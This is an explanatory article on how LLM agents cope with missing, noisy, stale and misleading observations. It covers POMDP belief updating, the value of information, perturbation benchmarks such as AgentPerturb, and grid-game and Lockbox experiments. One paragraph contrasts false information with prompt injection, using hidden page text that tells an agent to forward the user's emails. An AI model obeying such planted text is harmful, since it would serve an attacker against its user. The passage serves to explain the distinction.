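# How LLM agents handle noisy, partial and misleading observations

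## What an agent observes and what is true

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. An LLM agent is an LLM working in a loop, in which it reads an observation, chooses an action, and reads the result as its next observation. The action may be a search query, a terminal command, a click on a web page or a movement of a robot arm. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds whatever comes back (search results, an error message, a screenshot) to what the model reads before its next choice. The loop runs until the agent declares the task finished or reaches a step limit.

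The state is what is true of the environment at a given moment, whether or not the agent can see it. An observation is what the agent receives about the state. The agent learns about its environment during a task only through observations. If a coding agent runs a set of tests and reads "0 failures", it has observed a line of text, and the program may still be broken.

In an example from *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent calls an API, an interface through which one program uses another, and the call times out several times in a row. The service may have broken down permanently, or it may be rejecting requests for a few minutes because it has received too many. The agent sees the same timeout in either case, so it cannot tell from the timeouts alone which state the service is in. This condition, called partial observability, is normal for agents at work. *Agent-BRACE*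 (2026) lists software engineering, web navigation and research among the tasks in which a model must infer a complex state from incomplete observations over many steps.

### The formal model

The standard mathematical description of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six parts:

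- a set S of states;
- a set A of actions;
- a set Ω of observations;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent could always see the state, the observations and the observation function would be unnecessary, and the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process.

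The model is much older than language models. Karl Johan Åström published an early version in 1965, and researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of problems such as scheduling and inventory, developed it further. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, credited this earlier work when they applied the approach to artificial intelligence. Their 1998 paper opens with a robot finding its way around an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it turns, and it sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. It may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If it kept only its single best guess, it would lose the useful information that it still needs to find out which floor it is on.

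For this reason, Kaelbling and colleagues have the agent keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states given everything observed so far. A correctly computed belief is a "sufficient statistic" of the past, meaning that more detail about earlier actions and observations would add no information about the present state and would not raise the expected reward. An ideal agent can therefore forget its history and choose actions from the belief alone.

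After each action a and observation o, the agent turns its old belief b into a new belief b′ in two steps. The first is prediction, which allows for the effects of the action and for changes in the world:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The second is correction by the observation, which is Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · b̄(s′) / Pr(o | a, b)

The updated probability of each state is its probability after the action, before accounting for the observation, multiplied by the probability of the observation in that state, and divided by the sum of these products over all states so that the probabilities add up to 1.

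### A worked example

Suppose that a web service is down with probability 0.1, and that a health check is right 90% of the time, whether the service is up or down. Suppose also, for now, that the service does not change while the agent is checking, so the prediction step leaves the agent's belief unchanged. The check can return "down" because the service is down and the check is right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or because the service is up and the check is wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. After a "down" result, the probability that the service is down is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. False alarms are as common as true ones because the service is up much more often than it is down.

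A second, independent "down" raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If the second check had returned "up", the probability would have gone back to 0.1. Both results assume that the checks are independent; a second report that only copies the first leaves the probability at 0.5.

Now suppose the service can change state. Each hour, a broken service has a 45% chance of recovering and a working one has a 5% chance of failing, so in the long run it is down a tenth of the time. If an agent put the probability that the service is down at 0.9 and then didn't check for an hour, it should lower that probability to 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, and after two hours to 0.3. It should do this even without new evidence, because the service may have recovered since the last check. This step is easy to forget. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) report in *Belief-State Engine* that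 the algorithm in an earlier version of their paper accidentally left it out, which produces wrong beliefs whenever the state can change.

An agent can also learn roughly where it is from observations that all look the same. Kaelbling and colleagues describe four squares in a row from west to east, of which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts out believing that it is equally likely to be in any of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it stays put if the end of the row blocks its way. If it still does not see the goal, its belief that it is in the easternmost square rises from 0.333 to 0.45. After a second attempt with the same result, that belief rises to 0.736.

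### What a language model keeps instead

An LLM agent usually doesn't keep an explicit probability for what it believes about the state. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), which studies embodied agents in text-only environments, reports that the model commonly receives the instruction and the whole history of observations and actions, and that any belief about the state is implicit in its reasoning about the next step. *PABU* (2026) explains that standard agents work from the full, growing transcript because in real tasks nobody knows the transition probabilities or the ideal way to condense a history into a belief. After two failed health checks, for example, the transcript contains two lines reading "down" but no record of whether the right degree of confidence is 0.5 or 0.9.

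In principle, an agent that reads the entire history could do at least as well as one that reads only the belief, because the belief is a function of the history. Chattopadhayay and Halder agree, but argue that this fails in practice because a language model responds to the wording of a history as well as to its evidence. Two transcripts can justify the same belief and still differ in order, formatting, length or leftover reasoning. In the unchanging version of the health-check example, "down" then "up" and "up" then "down" both lead to a belief of 0.1, but a model may act differently on the two. Chattopadhayay and Halder attribute several familiar failures to this sensitivity: agents commit while the evidence is still ambiguous, settle on one hypothesis after a single informative observation, and drift as the transcript lengthens. A long transcript may also exceed the model's context window,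 the amount of text it can read at once, and a shortened history may no longer contain everything needed to compute the belief.

Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, are more hopeful. They note that developers do not explicitly train language models to update beliefs, but that a model's reasoning can approximate Bayes' rule well enough to plan in unfamiliar tasks. This requires that the history contain informative observations and that the model's assumptions about how the environment behaves be roughly correct. Their disagreement with Chattopadhayay and Halder is therefore mainly about how often the approximation holds, which only experiments can settle. The ideal agent is a standard for comparison that no system can be expected to match exactly, because finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps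 is finite, which makes large cases infeasible in practice, and undecidable when the number is unlimited.

### Four kinds of faulty observation

Observations fail in different ways, and a remedy for one failure may be useless against another.

A missing observation leaves out part of the state that matters to the task. For example, an agent asks for a customer's orders and receives the first twenty, with no sign that there are more. The orders it received are accurate, but reading the page again won't reveal the rest, so the agent has to make a different request. Fang and Ke built a missing observation into a block-stacking game, where the agent starts without knowing what its inventory holds and has to inspect it.

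Observation noise consists of unintended errors that do not push the agent toward a particular wrong conclusion. An agent reading a blurred photograph of a receipt can mistake a 3 for an 8 on one reading and for a 5 on the next. The office robot's observations are noisy when a T-junction looks like an L-junction. Repeating an observation works well if the errors are independent, as when the second health check took the agent from 0.5 to 0.9.

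A stale observation was true when made but no longer matches the current state. For example, an agent may find free seats on a flight in the morning that are gone when it tries to book them in the afternoon. An agent's own records can also go stale. After an API times out, an agent with long-term memory may store the note "API X failed" and avoid the service in later sessions. If the cause was a temporary limit on requests, the API soon works again, but the agent never makes the call that would correct its note. Liao and colleagues call this self-reinforcing error.

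A misleading observation supports a false conclusion, whether by accident or by design, as with invented customer reviews. In a paint-mixing task by Fang and Ke, some tubes are mislabeled, and an agent that trusts the label pours the wrong color. Rereading the label gives the same wrong word, so an agent that treats the second reading as new evidence only becomes more confident in its mistake. Squeezing out a little paint is a better way to check the color.

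These categories overlap somewhat, since an out-of-date price also misleads. In a POMDP, an agent with an accurate observation function can allow for gaps and noise, and one with an accurate transition function can allow for out-of-date observations. Misleading observations are harder to handle because they tend to mislead the agent through an error in its own model, such as assuming that labels are nearly always right in a place where they are not.

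False information differs from prompt injection, which is text placed in an observation to give the agent instructions. An agent that believes a wrong price on a product page is still pursuing the user's goal, but from a false premise. If it obeys a hidden line on the page ordering it to forward the user's emails, it has started to serve someone else. Prompt injection raises the question of whose commands an agent should follow and has its own attacks and defenses, while the study of noisy and misleading observations concerns what the agent takes to be true.

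### Why a free observation should do no harm

An ideal decision maker acting alone is never better off skipping an observation, even one that may be wrong, as long as looking does not itself reduce its reward. It can still do whatever it would have done without the observation, and it changes course only when the change has a higher expected reward.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, generalized the idea. He called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected losses attainable with the second are also attainable with the first. He proved that this holds whenever someone could imitate the second experiment by adding randomness to the results of the first. For instance, a health check that is right 70% of the time is equivalent to the 90% check with a random quarter of its answers reversed, so nobody has reason to prefer it. Having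 no check is the extreme case, equivalent to throwing the answer away. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states that every Bayesian decision maker can expect at least as much utility with the more informative signal.

Suppose a needless restart of a working service has a loss of 1, leaving a broken service alone has a loss of 5, and the correct choice has no loss. Without a check, the best policy is to leave the service alone, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. With one check that adds no loss of its own, the agent restarts the service on "down" and leaves it alone on "up". It then restarts a working service 9% of the time and leaves a broken one alone 1% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14. The check reduces the expected loss by 0.36, so an agent should run it only if doing so adds no more than that. If a needless restart had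 a loss of 10 instead, one "down" would not justify restarting. The agent would leave the service alone whatever the result, and the check would be worth nothing.

The guarantee holds on average, not in every case. In a 1967 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Ronald Howard analyzed a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost lies between 0 and 1 and the lowest rival bid between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely. Learning the exact cost beforehand raises the company's expected profit from 27/96 to 28/96. Yet with probability 7/32 the company earns less than it would have without knowing the cost. For example, it may learn that its cost is low, lower its bid, and make less on a contract it would have won anyway. The information was accurate and the lower bid was the right decision given what the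 company knew, but the lowest rival bid happened to be high.

Real agents may not meet the conditions for this result. Other parties may change their behavior if they know that the agent has looked. A language model may also fail to ignore a false or irrelevant observation, because the observation stays in its context. And the agent must judge correctly how reliable its source is. Suppose, with the first set of costs, that the health check is actually a coin flip but the agent believes it is 90% accurate. Half the time the check returns "down" and the agent restarts the service, at an expected cost of 0.9. The other half of the time it waits, at an expected cost of 0.5. The average is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for an agent that never looked.

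## How the experiments are built and scored

An agent that fails after reading a bad observation might have failed the same task with perfect information. To tell whether the observation caused the failure, experimenters need a comparison, and what they can conclude depends on which comparison they use.

### Four designs

The most common design is the clean and perturbed pair, in which an agent does the same task once with normal observations and once with altered ones. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models this way on airline, retail and delivery tasks and on questions that require a search. Ideally the experimenter changes only what the agent sees, because changing the environment too could make the task itself harder. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), for example, the agent receives the current observation, one from an earlier state, or an empty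 one, while the environment stays the same.

A pair is uninformative if the agent never encounters the alteration. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) attached two types of fault to tools that a correct solution uses, but the faults took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials. The other trials effectively repeated the clean run, and counting them as perturbed makes an agent look more robust than it is. *When Tools Fail* (2026) avoids much of this problem by applying the fault to whichever tool the agent calls first when several could do the job.

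A sweep changes one property in steps and holds the rest fixed. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a game that suits this method, in which an agent on a 9 × 9 grid sees only the 5 × 5 window around it and must spend energy to look further. An experimenter could shrink the window in steps to find the size at which the agent can no longer play well, whereas a single pair of conditions would show performance at only two sizes. However, few real tasks have a property that can be adjusted in this way.

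When agents run freely, they reach a fault with different histories, and one of them may already have seen the evidence that exposes it. Replay avoids this by giving every agent the same history. The experimenter stops a recorded successful run at a chosen step, replaces one observation with a wrong value, and has each agent continue from there. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with e-commerce workflows. However, none of the agents produced the history they are given, and they might have behaved differently after their own.

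None of these designs shows how well an agent could have done. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) uses 60 story worlds small enough for a program to list every hidden state and compute the best policy exactly. This also makes it possible to score each step by its regret, which is how much the step lowers expected success. In one group of 30 worlds, even the best policy succeeds only about 90% of the time, so an agent that fails a tenth of those tasks may have made no mistakes. This method requires the designer to specify every probability, which nobody can do for the open web.

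### Keeping the altered task solvable

An agent must still be able to find a way to complete the altered task from what it sees. If an alteration deletes the only copy of a flight number the task requires, every agent fails, and the drop in score doesn't show how well any of them handles missing information.

Wang and colleagues require their noise generator to keep each task solvable. Within that limit, they tuned its prompt to hurt the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible, then used the same prompt for every model. Their results therefore show how much noise tuned to do harm can lower performance, but they don't estimate the effect of ordinary faults.

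Checks of solvability vary in strength:

- For *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a test of web agents, reviewers confirmed by hand that at least one solution path exists in each of six conditions. It warns readers not to take this as a measure of human performance. A path can also exist without an agent having any reason to try it.
- *SCOPER* (2026), which tests agents that direct simulated robots, keeps only tasks that a teacher agent completes with the failures switched on. Ten people also attempted tasks with the same images and tools as the models.
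- *EmbodiedLab* (2026), in which agents run physical experiments, has a reference solution that takes every reading from the agent's own instruments and never uses the hidden parameters. It also rules out easy guessing: on tasks that ask for a measurement, the best fixed answer given without an experiment is close enough in only 4% of instances.

In *RITE*, an agent can always recover by calling the tool again, which returns the true value. A tool that is actually broken may repeat its error.

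Some experiments block the task on purpose, because stopping can be the right response. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) pairs each blocked task with a feasible version, so an agent that refused everything would do well on the blocked tasks but badly on the feasible ones. *Bench2Robust* (2026) divides tasks into those whose original path still works, those that require a different path, and those with no path left. A single average over all three groups would hide whether an agent gives up too early or too late.

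### AgentPerturb

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, published in October, applied the paired design to ten recent models. They altered one of four targets at a time:

- the user's request;
- the procedure, meaning the policies and how-to documents that govern the task;
- the context carried over from earlier, such as past dialogue and summaries;
- the tool contract, which describes each tool's name, arguments and output.

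The researchers altered each of the four targets by removing needed information, adding irrelevant information, or making something incorrect, which gives twelve kinds of alteration. Every model attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers long jobs across several software applications. Each model ran every task once unaltered and once with each alteration, for a total of 300 altered runs per model on each benchmark.

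The study tests flawed instructions and background information more than flawed observations during a task. Most of these alterations are not faulty readings of a changing environment, and even the changes to tools affect only the description the agent reads beforehand, not the live results.

In one task, the agent must calculate how much enterprise value an acquisition adds. The answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars, where 17.1 is the buyer's trading multiple, 4.5 is the multiple it pays, and 466 is the target's earnings. To alter the task, the experimenters removed 17.1 from a plan in the earlier conversation, but the number still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent could also have asked a simulated user, which the experimenters had set up to supply missing information. It did neither, and reported the purchase price, 4.5 × 466 = 2,097.0,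 as the answer.

Every model lost ground on both benchmarks:

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean → altered | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean → altered | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
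| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

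More capable models tended to lose a smaller share, but the link was weak and, with only ten models, not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on the general capability index that Xu and colleagues used, but on APEX-Agents Pro lost 4.4% and Flash lost 46.6%. The models' rankings on the two benchmarks were also almost independent. Kimi-K3 lost the least on APEX-Agents but came sixth on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should measure robustness in the environment where they plan to use the agent. That advice is sensible, but with rankings based on only 25 tasks, the differences between them could be due to chance.

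The most harmful alteration also differed between benchmarks in the five models for which this breakdown exists. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other alteration. On APEX-Agents, incorrect procedures did the most damage, but only slightly more than several other alterations. Small edits could do more harm than large ones. When the experimenters gave Hunyuan-3-High a false description of a tool, its success rate fell by 21.1 points, compared with 5.3 when they removed a tool. This may be because a false description triggers no error message, but each edit was tested on 19 cases, so the drops represent four lost tasks and one.

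### Points, percentages and cost

Hunyuan-3-High's fall from 16.0 to 8.3 on Toolathlon is an absolute drop of 7.7 points. Its relative degradation, the share of the clean score C that disappears when the perturbed score is P, is much larger:

100(C − P)/C = 100 × (16.0 − 8.3)/16.0 = 48.1%

A ranking can reverse depending on whether losses are measured in points or as a share of the score. On Toolathlon, Kimi-K3 lost 9.0 points, which is more than Hunyuan-3-High lost, but this was a smaller share of its score (28.1%). The average model lost 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and 6.6 on Toolathlon, but the relative loss was larger on Toolathlon. The two benchmarks' scales also differ, because APEX-Agents gives partial credit and Toolathlon doesn't.

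Absolute drops make weak models look more robust than they are, because these models have few points to lose. Relative degradation corrects for this but becomes unstable when the clean score is low. For example, Hunyuan-3-High's clean score of 16.0 represents four successes in 25 attempts. With the same altered score, its relative degradation would have been 58% with one more clean success and 31% with one fewer.

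An average loss can be calculated in more than one way. The 26.4% for Toolathlon is the loss in the averaged score, whereas the average of the ten models' individual losses is 29.9%. Wang and colleagues report an "average accuracy drop of 20.8%" without saying whether they mean percentage points or a share of the original accuracy. For search tasks they give 16.8%, but the scores in their results fall by about seven points, so the percentages must be relative.

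A success rate also doesn't show how many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) an agent uses to succeed. When Xu and colleagues altered the task, Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average, and its successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The median hardly changed because the increase came from a few very long runs, some of them close to endless loops. An operator would therefore pay about the usual amount for most tasks and far more for a few. Other measures cover what happens during a run. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) traces the stage at which a failure begins, and some studies of agents that use computer screens count how often an alteration changes the agent's next action.

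Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after passing the clean one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. It expressed brief doubt in two, and in the remaining one it stated a problem and gave up. It never raised the possibility that someone had altered its input. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps.

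The 30 audited runs illustrate one model's failures, but they can't show whether doubt helps, because the audit left out the runs in which the agent recovered. Only ten of them come from APEX-Agents, where the model's score fell by 41 points over 300 altered runs, so those ten account for a small part of the fall.

### Weaknesses of the method

Models often write the test material. In *AgentPerturb*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose what to alter, a model wrote the alterations, and another model judged whether each task was still solvable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the ten models tested. If the judge passes an unsolvable task, the resulting failures count as fragility.

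Many studies use a model to label what an agent did, though Xu and colleagues used the benchmarks' own graders for task scores. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) measured agreement between two such model judges using kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.58 when the judges sorted agents' behavior into categories, but 0.91 when they compared answers with the known truth. Claims about how often agents "noticed" a problem therefore deserve more caution than claims about how often they got the answer wrong.

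The most serious gap is that few studies measure how much two clean runs differ. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks with identical settings. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable. The standard deviation across runs was often around 1.5 points. Other things being equal, it would be about 4.5 times as large with 25 tasks, or nearly 7 points, which is close to Hunyuan-3-High's entire drop on Toolathlon.

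*AgentPerturb* has only one clean run per task, so many of its individual figures are rough. Its overall finding that the alterations lower scores is much more reliable, because all 20 scores fell. If the alterations had no effect, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and the chance of all 20 falling would be roughly one in a million.

Choosing cases by their result on a clean run, without perturbations, biases the comparison. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested perturbations on eight episodes that had all succeeded when clean, so the success count could only stay the same or fall. In the full test, the same task succeeded in only 42 of 50 episodes. The audit of DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the same problem, since some of its 30 failures might also have happened on a second clean run. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of GLM-5.1 produced nearly the same overall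 score, but 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.

Experimenters can control for random variation between runs with a placebo, repeating the run without the alteration and counting how often the outcome changes anyway. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) did this with a robot policy and subtracted the placebo's effect from that of the treatment. Three runs of that policy from the same starting point disagreed in 39% to 60% of cases. *ReplayRCA* (2026) likewise replays the agent's original action from the step where it would otherwise intervene. Among studies of bad observations, *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) repeated clean runs five times on 20 tasks and found that the sequence of steps usually varied little. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) kept the corrupted items fixed,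 repeated its main tests three times and reported confidence intervals.

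## Partial views and noisy readings in games and robots

Games and mechanical puzzles are useful for studying noisy observations because the experimenter knows the true state at every step and controls how the agent's observations differ from it. Two 2026 studies that used them reported that some agents succeeded more often when part of what they read was false. Blackwell's theorem rules this out for an ideal decision maker, so the gain must come from chance, the design of the task, or a weakness in the agent that the noise offsets.

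### A grid game with a small window

For *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, published in February 2026, Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka had five models play a game on a square grid. The agent must collect three key fragments and then open a door. It reads the 5 × 5 block of cells around it as text symbols, along with its energy, its recent actions and a short log of events. Several things separate this view from the true state:

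- Observation noise turns some symbols into wrong ones or question marks.
- Hidden cells have no fixed content until the agent uses an action called MEASURE, which turns the nearby ones into ordinary tiles at random.
- Rule tiles follow a rule that the agent has to discover. If its energy is high, interacting with one produces a key fragment half the time. If its energy is low and a hazard lies next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard. Otherwise the tile becomes empty.

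Another action, SCAN, widens the view for one step. SCAN and MEASURE both use energy, and when an agent is low on energy, its moves fail more often.

In the main test, all the difficulties were active at once. Each game had a noise rate between 0 and 20%, so at the average rate about 2.5 of the 25 cells in view were wrong or unreadable. Up to 20% of cells were hidden, and up to 10% of moves failed. Hazards could spread, conditions changed every 25 steps, and the game moved the agent to another cell every 50. Each model played 50 games on each size of grid:

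| Model | Success, 6 × 6 | Success, 8 × 8 | Success, 10 × 10 | Steps per win, 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% | 73.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% | – |

The window hides much more on the large grid. The outer cells are always walls, so a 6 × 6 grid has a 4 × 4 interior, which an agent can see in full from any of the four middle cells. A 10 × 10 grid has 64 interior cells, of which the agent sees at most 25. Every model did worse on the largest grid than on the smallest, but the drop ranged from 2 to 22 points, and two models did worst on the middle size. A larger grid also means longer walks and more disruptions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the window. With 50 games, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points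 either way. The scores are precise enough to show that Qwen3 was far behind, but not to rank the other four models.

Some of the failures may have been unavoidable. The agent needs three key fragments, but the game places only two on the map, so the third has to come from a rule tile or a hidden cell. On a map with two rule tiles and no hidden cells, if each tile gives one chance, even a perfect player would find the third fragment only 75% of the time. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka do not report the best achievable success rate.

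The four stronger models used SCAN and MEASURE mostly in the first few steps and then mostly moved. This makes sense, since early information can guide every later choice. GPT-5 mini sensed the most and needed the fewest steps to win, but the step counts cover only the games each model won, so a model that loses its long games will look quick. Qwen3 hardly sensed at all and mostly interacted with tiles in front of it.

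### What the single-factor sweeps can show

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka separated these influences by switching off every difficulty but one and varying that one in steps. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did better with moderate observation noise than with none, whereas Gemini 3 Flash got worse at higher noise levels. When a small or moderate share of the map was hidden, GPT-5.2's performance dropped sharply, while Gemini 3 Pro's held up. GPT-5 mini did poorly with few hidden cells but much better at the highest setting.

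Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that more visible uncertainty can prompt an agent to investigate. GPT-5 mini's use of MEASURE rose from 0 to an average of 2.6 as hidden cells became more common. They also cite InfoSeeker, Fang and Ke's information-seeking agent, as related evidence.

However, each point in these sweeps averages only five games. If an agent had a 60% chance of winning each game at every noise level, two sets of five games would still differ by 40 percentage points or more about a third of the time. Peaks and dips of that size would appear even if noise had no effect.

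The hidden cells also change the game itself, not only what the agent can see. A hidden cell can turn into a key fragment or a rule tile when the agent measures it. A map with more hidden cells may therefore offer more ways to find the missing third fragment, so the agent could succeed more often without reasoning any better.

The prompt warned agents that observations "may be noisy or misleading" and told them to act robustly under uncertainty, so the results describe agents that expected noise. An agent without the warning might trust a misread tile more readily. The warning could also have lowered scores in the noise-free games by making agents doubt an accurate view, which would make moderate noise look helpful by comparison.

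In another sweep, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game teleported it every ten steps. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka think frequent teleports can let an agent explore without using its own moves. This result also rests on five games, but a second experiment gives stronger support for the idea that a disturbance can help a stuck agent recover.

### The Lockbox

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) tests an LLM agent on a Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle that biologists also use to study problem solving in animals. This one has four joints on a wooden panel, two that slide and two that turn. Each joint has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others, which the agent doesn't know in advance. At each step the agent picks a joint, a robot arm tries to move it, and the agent receives a new observation. It has 20 steps to move the target joint.

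On the real robot, OpenAI's o1 attempted the puzzle ten times each with color images, color images with depth, and an exact text description of every joint's position. It succeeded in eight of ten trials (80%) with each input. It reached 80% by step 11 with color images, but not until step 15 with the exact text description. A hand-written strategy modeled on human players reached 80% by step 9 and eventually solved every trial.

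Zenkri and Brock suspected that misreadings were helping o1. With color images, o1 misjudged the result of its action in 21.7% of steps on average. With text descriptions the figure was 4.9%, so the model sometimes contradicted a plain statement in its input. The depth images do not fit this explanation well, because they produced the most misreadings, 26.8%, but o1 was slower with them than with color images alone. With ten trials per input, the order of the three could also be due to chance.

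Zenkri and Brock therefore tested the idea in a simulation with no images. GPT-4o received a text description of the joints. The joints behaved normally, but with a fixed probability the simulation reported the opposite of what the model's last action had done. The model attempted the puzzle 30 times at each of seven probabilities from 0% to 60%.

When the reports were accurate, GPT-4o succeeded in seven of 30 trials (23.3%). Its success rate peaked at about 2.85 times that, or roughly 20 of 30, when 40% of the reports were false, and declined when more were false. This gain is much harder to dismiss as chance than the one in the grid game. If noise had no effect, a gap this large would appear at one or more of the six noisy settings in only about one in a hundred such experiments.

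### Why better information cannot explain the gain

The noisy reports were much less informative than the accurate ones. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a fraction p of the answers is reversed at random, the most information that each can carry is:

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.4, H(p) is about 0.971, so each report carries at most 0.029 bits, about 1/34 of what an accurate report can carry. If an ideal agent thought a joint was equally likely to have moved or stayed put, a report that it had moved would raise the agent's probability of movement only from 0.5 to 0.6.

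This limit applies to a single report, but a later description of the joints might show that an earlier one was false. Blackwell's theorem also covers that case, because an agent with accurate reports could reverse 40% of them itself. If GPT-4o had used its observations well, it would have done at least as well with accurate reports as with partly reversed ones.

The results at higher flip rates also suggest that GPT-4o's success depended on how it reacted to the reports rather than on how much information they carried. It did worse when reports were false 60% of the time than when they were false 40% of the time. Reports at the two rates are equally informative, because an agent that knows the rate can believe the opposite of what is usually false. GPT-4o did not know the rate.

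### Repeated action loops

Zenkri and Brock propose that the noise broke up loops of repeated actions. When a joint is blocked, trying it changes nothing, so the agent reads the same description again and is likely to make the same choice. A false report changes the text, which may lead the model to try another joint. They counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions occurred at least twice in a trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when reports were accurate. That share was about 26% lower at the 40% flip rate, where success was highest, and rose again with more noise.

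Groups in which a larger share of trials had loops tended to have lower success rates (r = −0.69). Differences in looping can statistically account for about half of the variation in success (r² = 0.48). We would expect this correlation if the explanation were right, but it does not show that fewer loops caused the extra successes.

One reason is that successful trials leave less time for loops. A trial ends when the agent moves the target joint, while a failed trial continues to step 20, giving the agent more time to repeat itself. By a rough calculation, 20 random choices among four joints contain a repeated, non-overlapping sequence of three about 75% of the time, compared with under 10% for eight choices. Anything that helped GPT-4o finish sooner would therefore reduce the loop count, even if loops had never kept it from succeeding. A loop rate of 80% is also not far above the roughly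 75% that random play would produce over 20 steps. Zenkri and Brock do not report how often a random player opens the box, so GPT-4o may simply have explored more randomly when given false reports.

A better test would leave the observations accurate and stop the repetition directly. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) did this with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Preventing the model from writing the same tool call again cut the share of runs with loops from 29% to 12% but did not change task success. Another intervention raised success by 17 points but did not change repetition. The first result shows that an agent can stop looping and still fail, though the findings may not carry over to larger models, since 18% of this model's actions were ordinary prose where the software expected a tool call.

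Other evidence on loops is correlational. *TIDE* (2026) found that four models improved less during a task when they looped more, and concluded that avoiding loops is necessary for improvement but not sufficient. Studies also define loops differently, so their loop rates are not comparable. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) looks for two alternating actions (A, B, A, B). *DeLoop* (2026) counts a repeated tool call only if it returns the same observation. *DeLoop*'s definition is the most useful for the Lockbox, because an agent may have a good reason to try a joint again after another joint has moved.

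Adding noise is a wasteful way to interrupt a loop, since software can detect the loop without corrupting any observations. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (Li, Yan and Mortazavi, 2026) describes an agent called GiG that stores each state it visits in a graph. When GiG returns to a stored state, the software adds a warning to the prompt. GiG outperformed earlier agents on three planning benchmarks, but it also reuses steps from its past successes, so the gain may not come from the warning.

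### Do newer models behave the same way?

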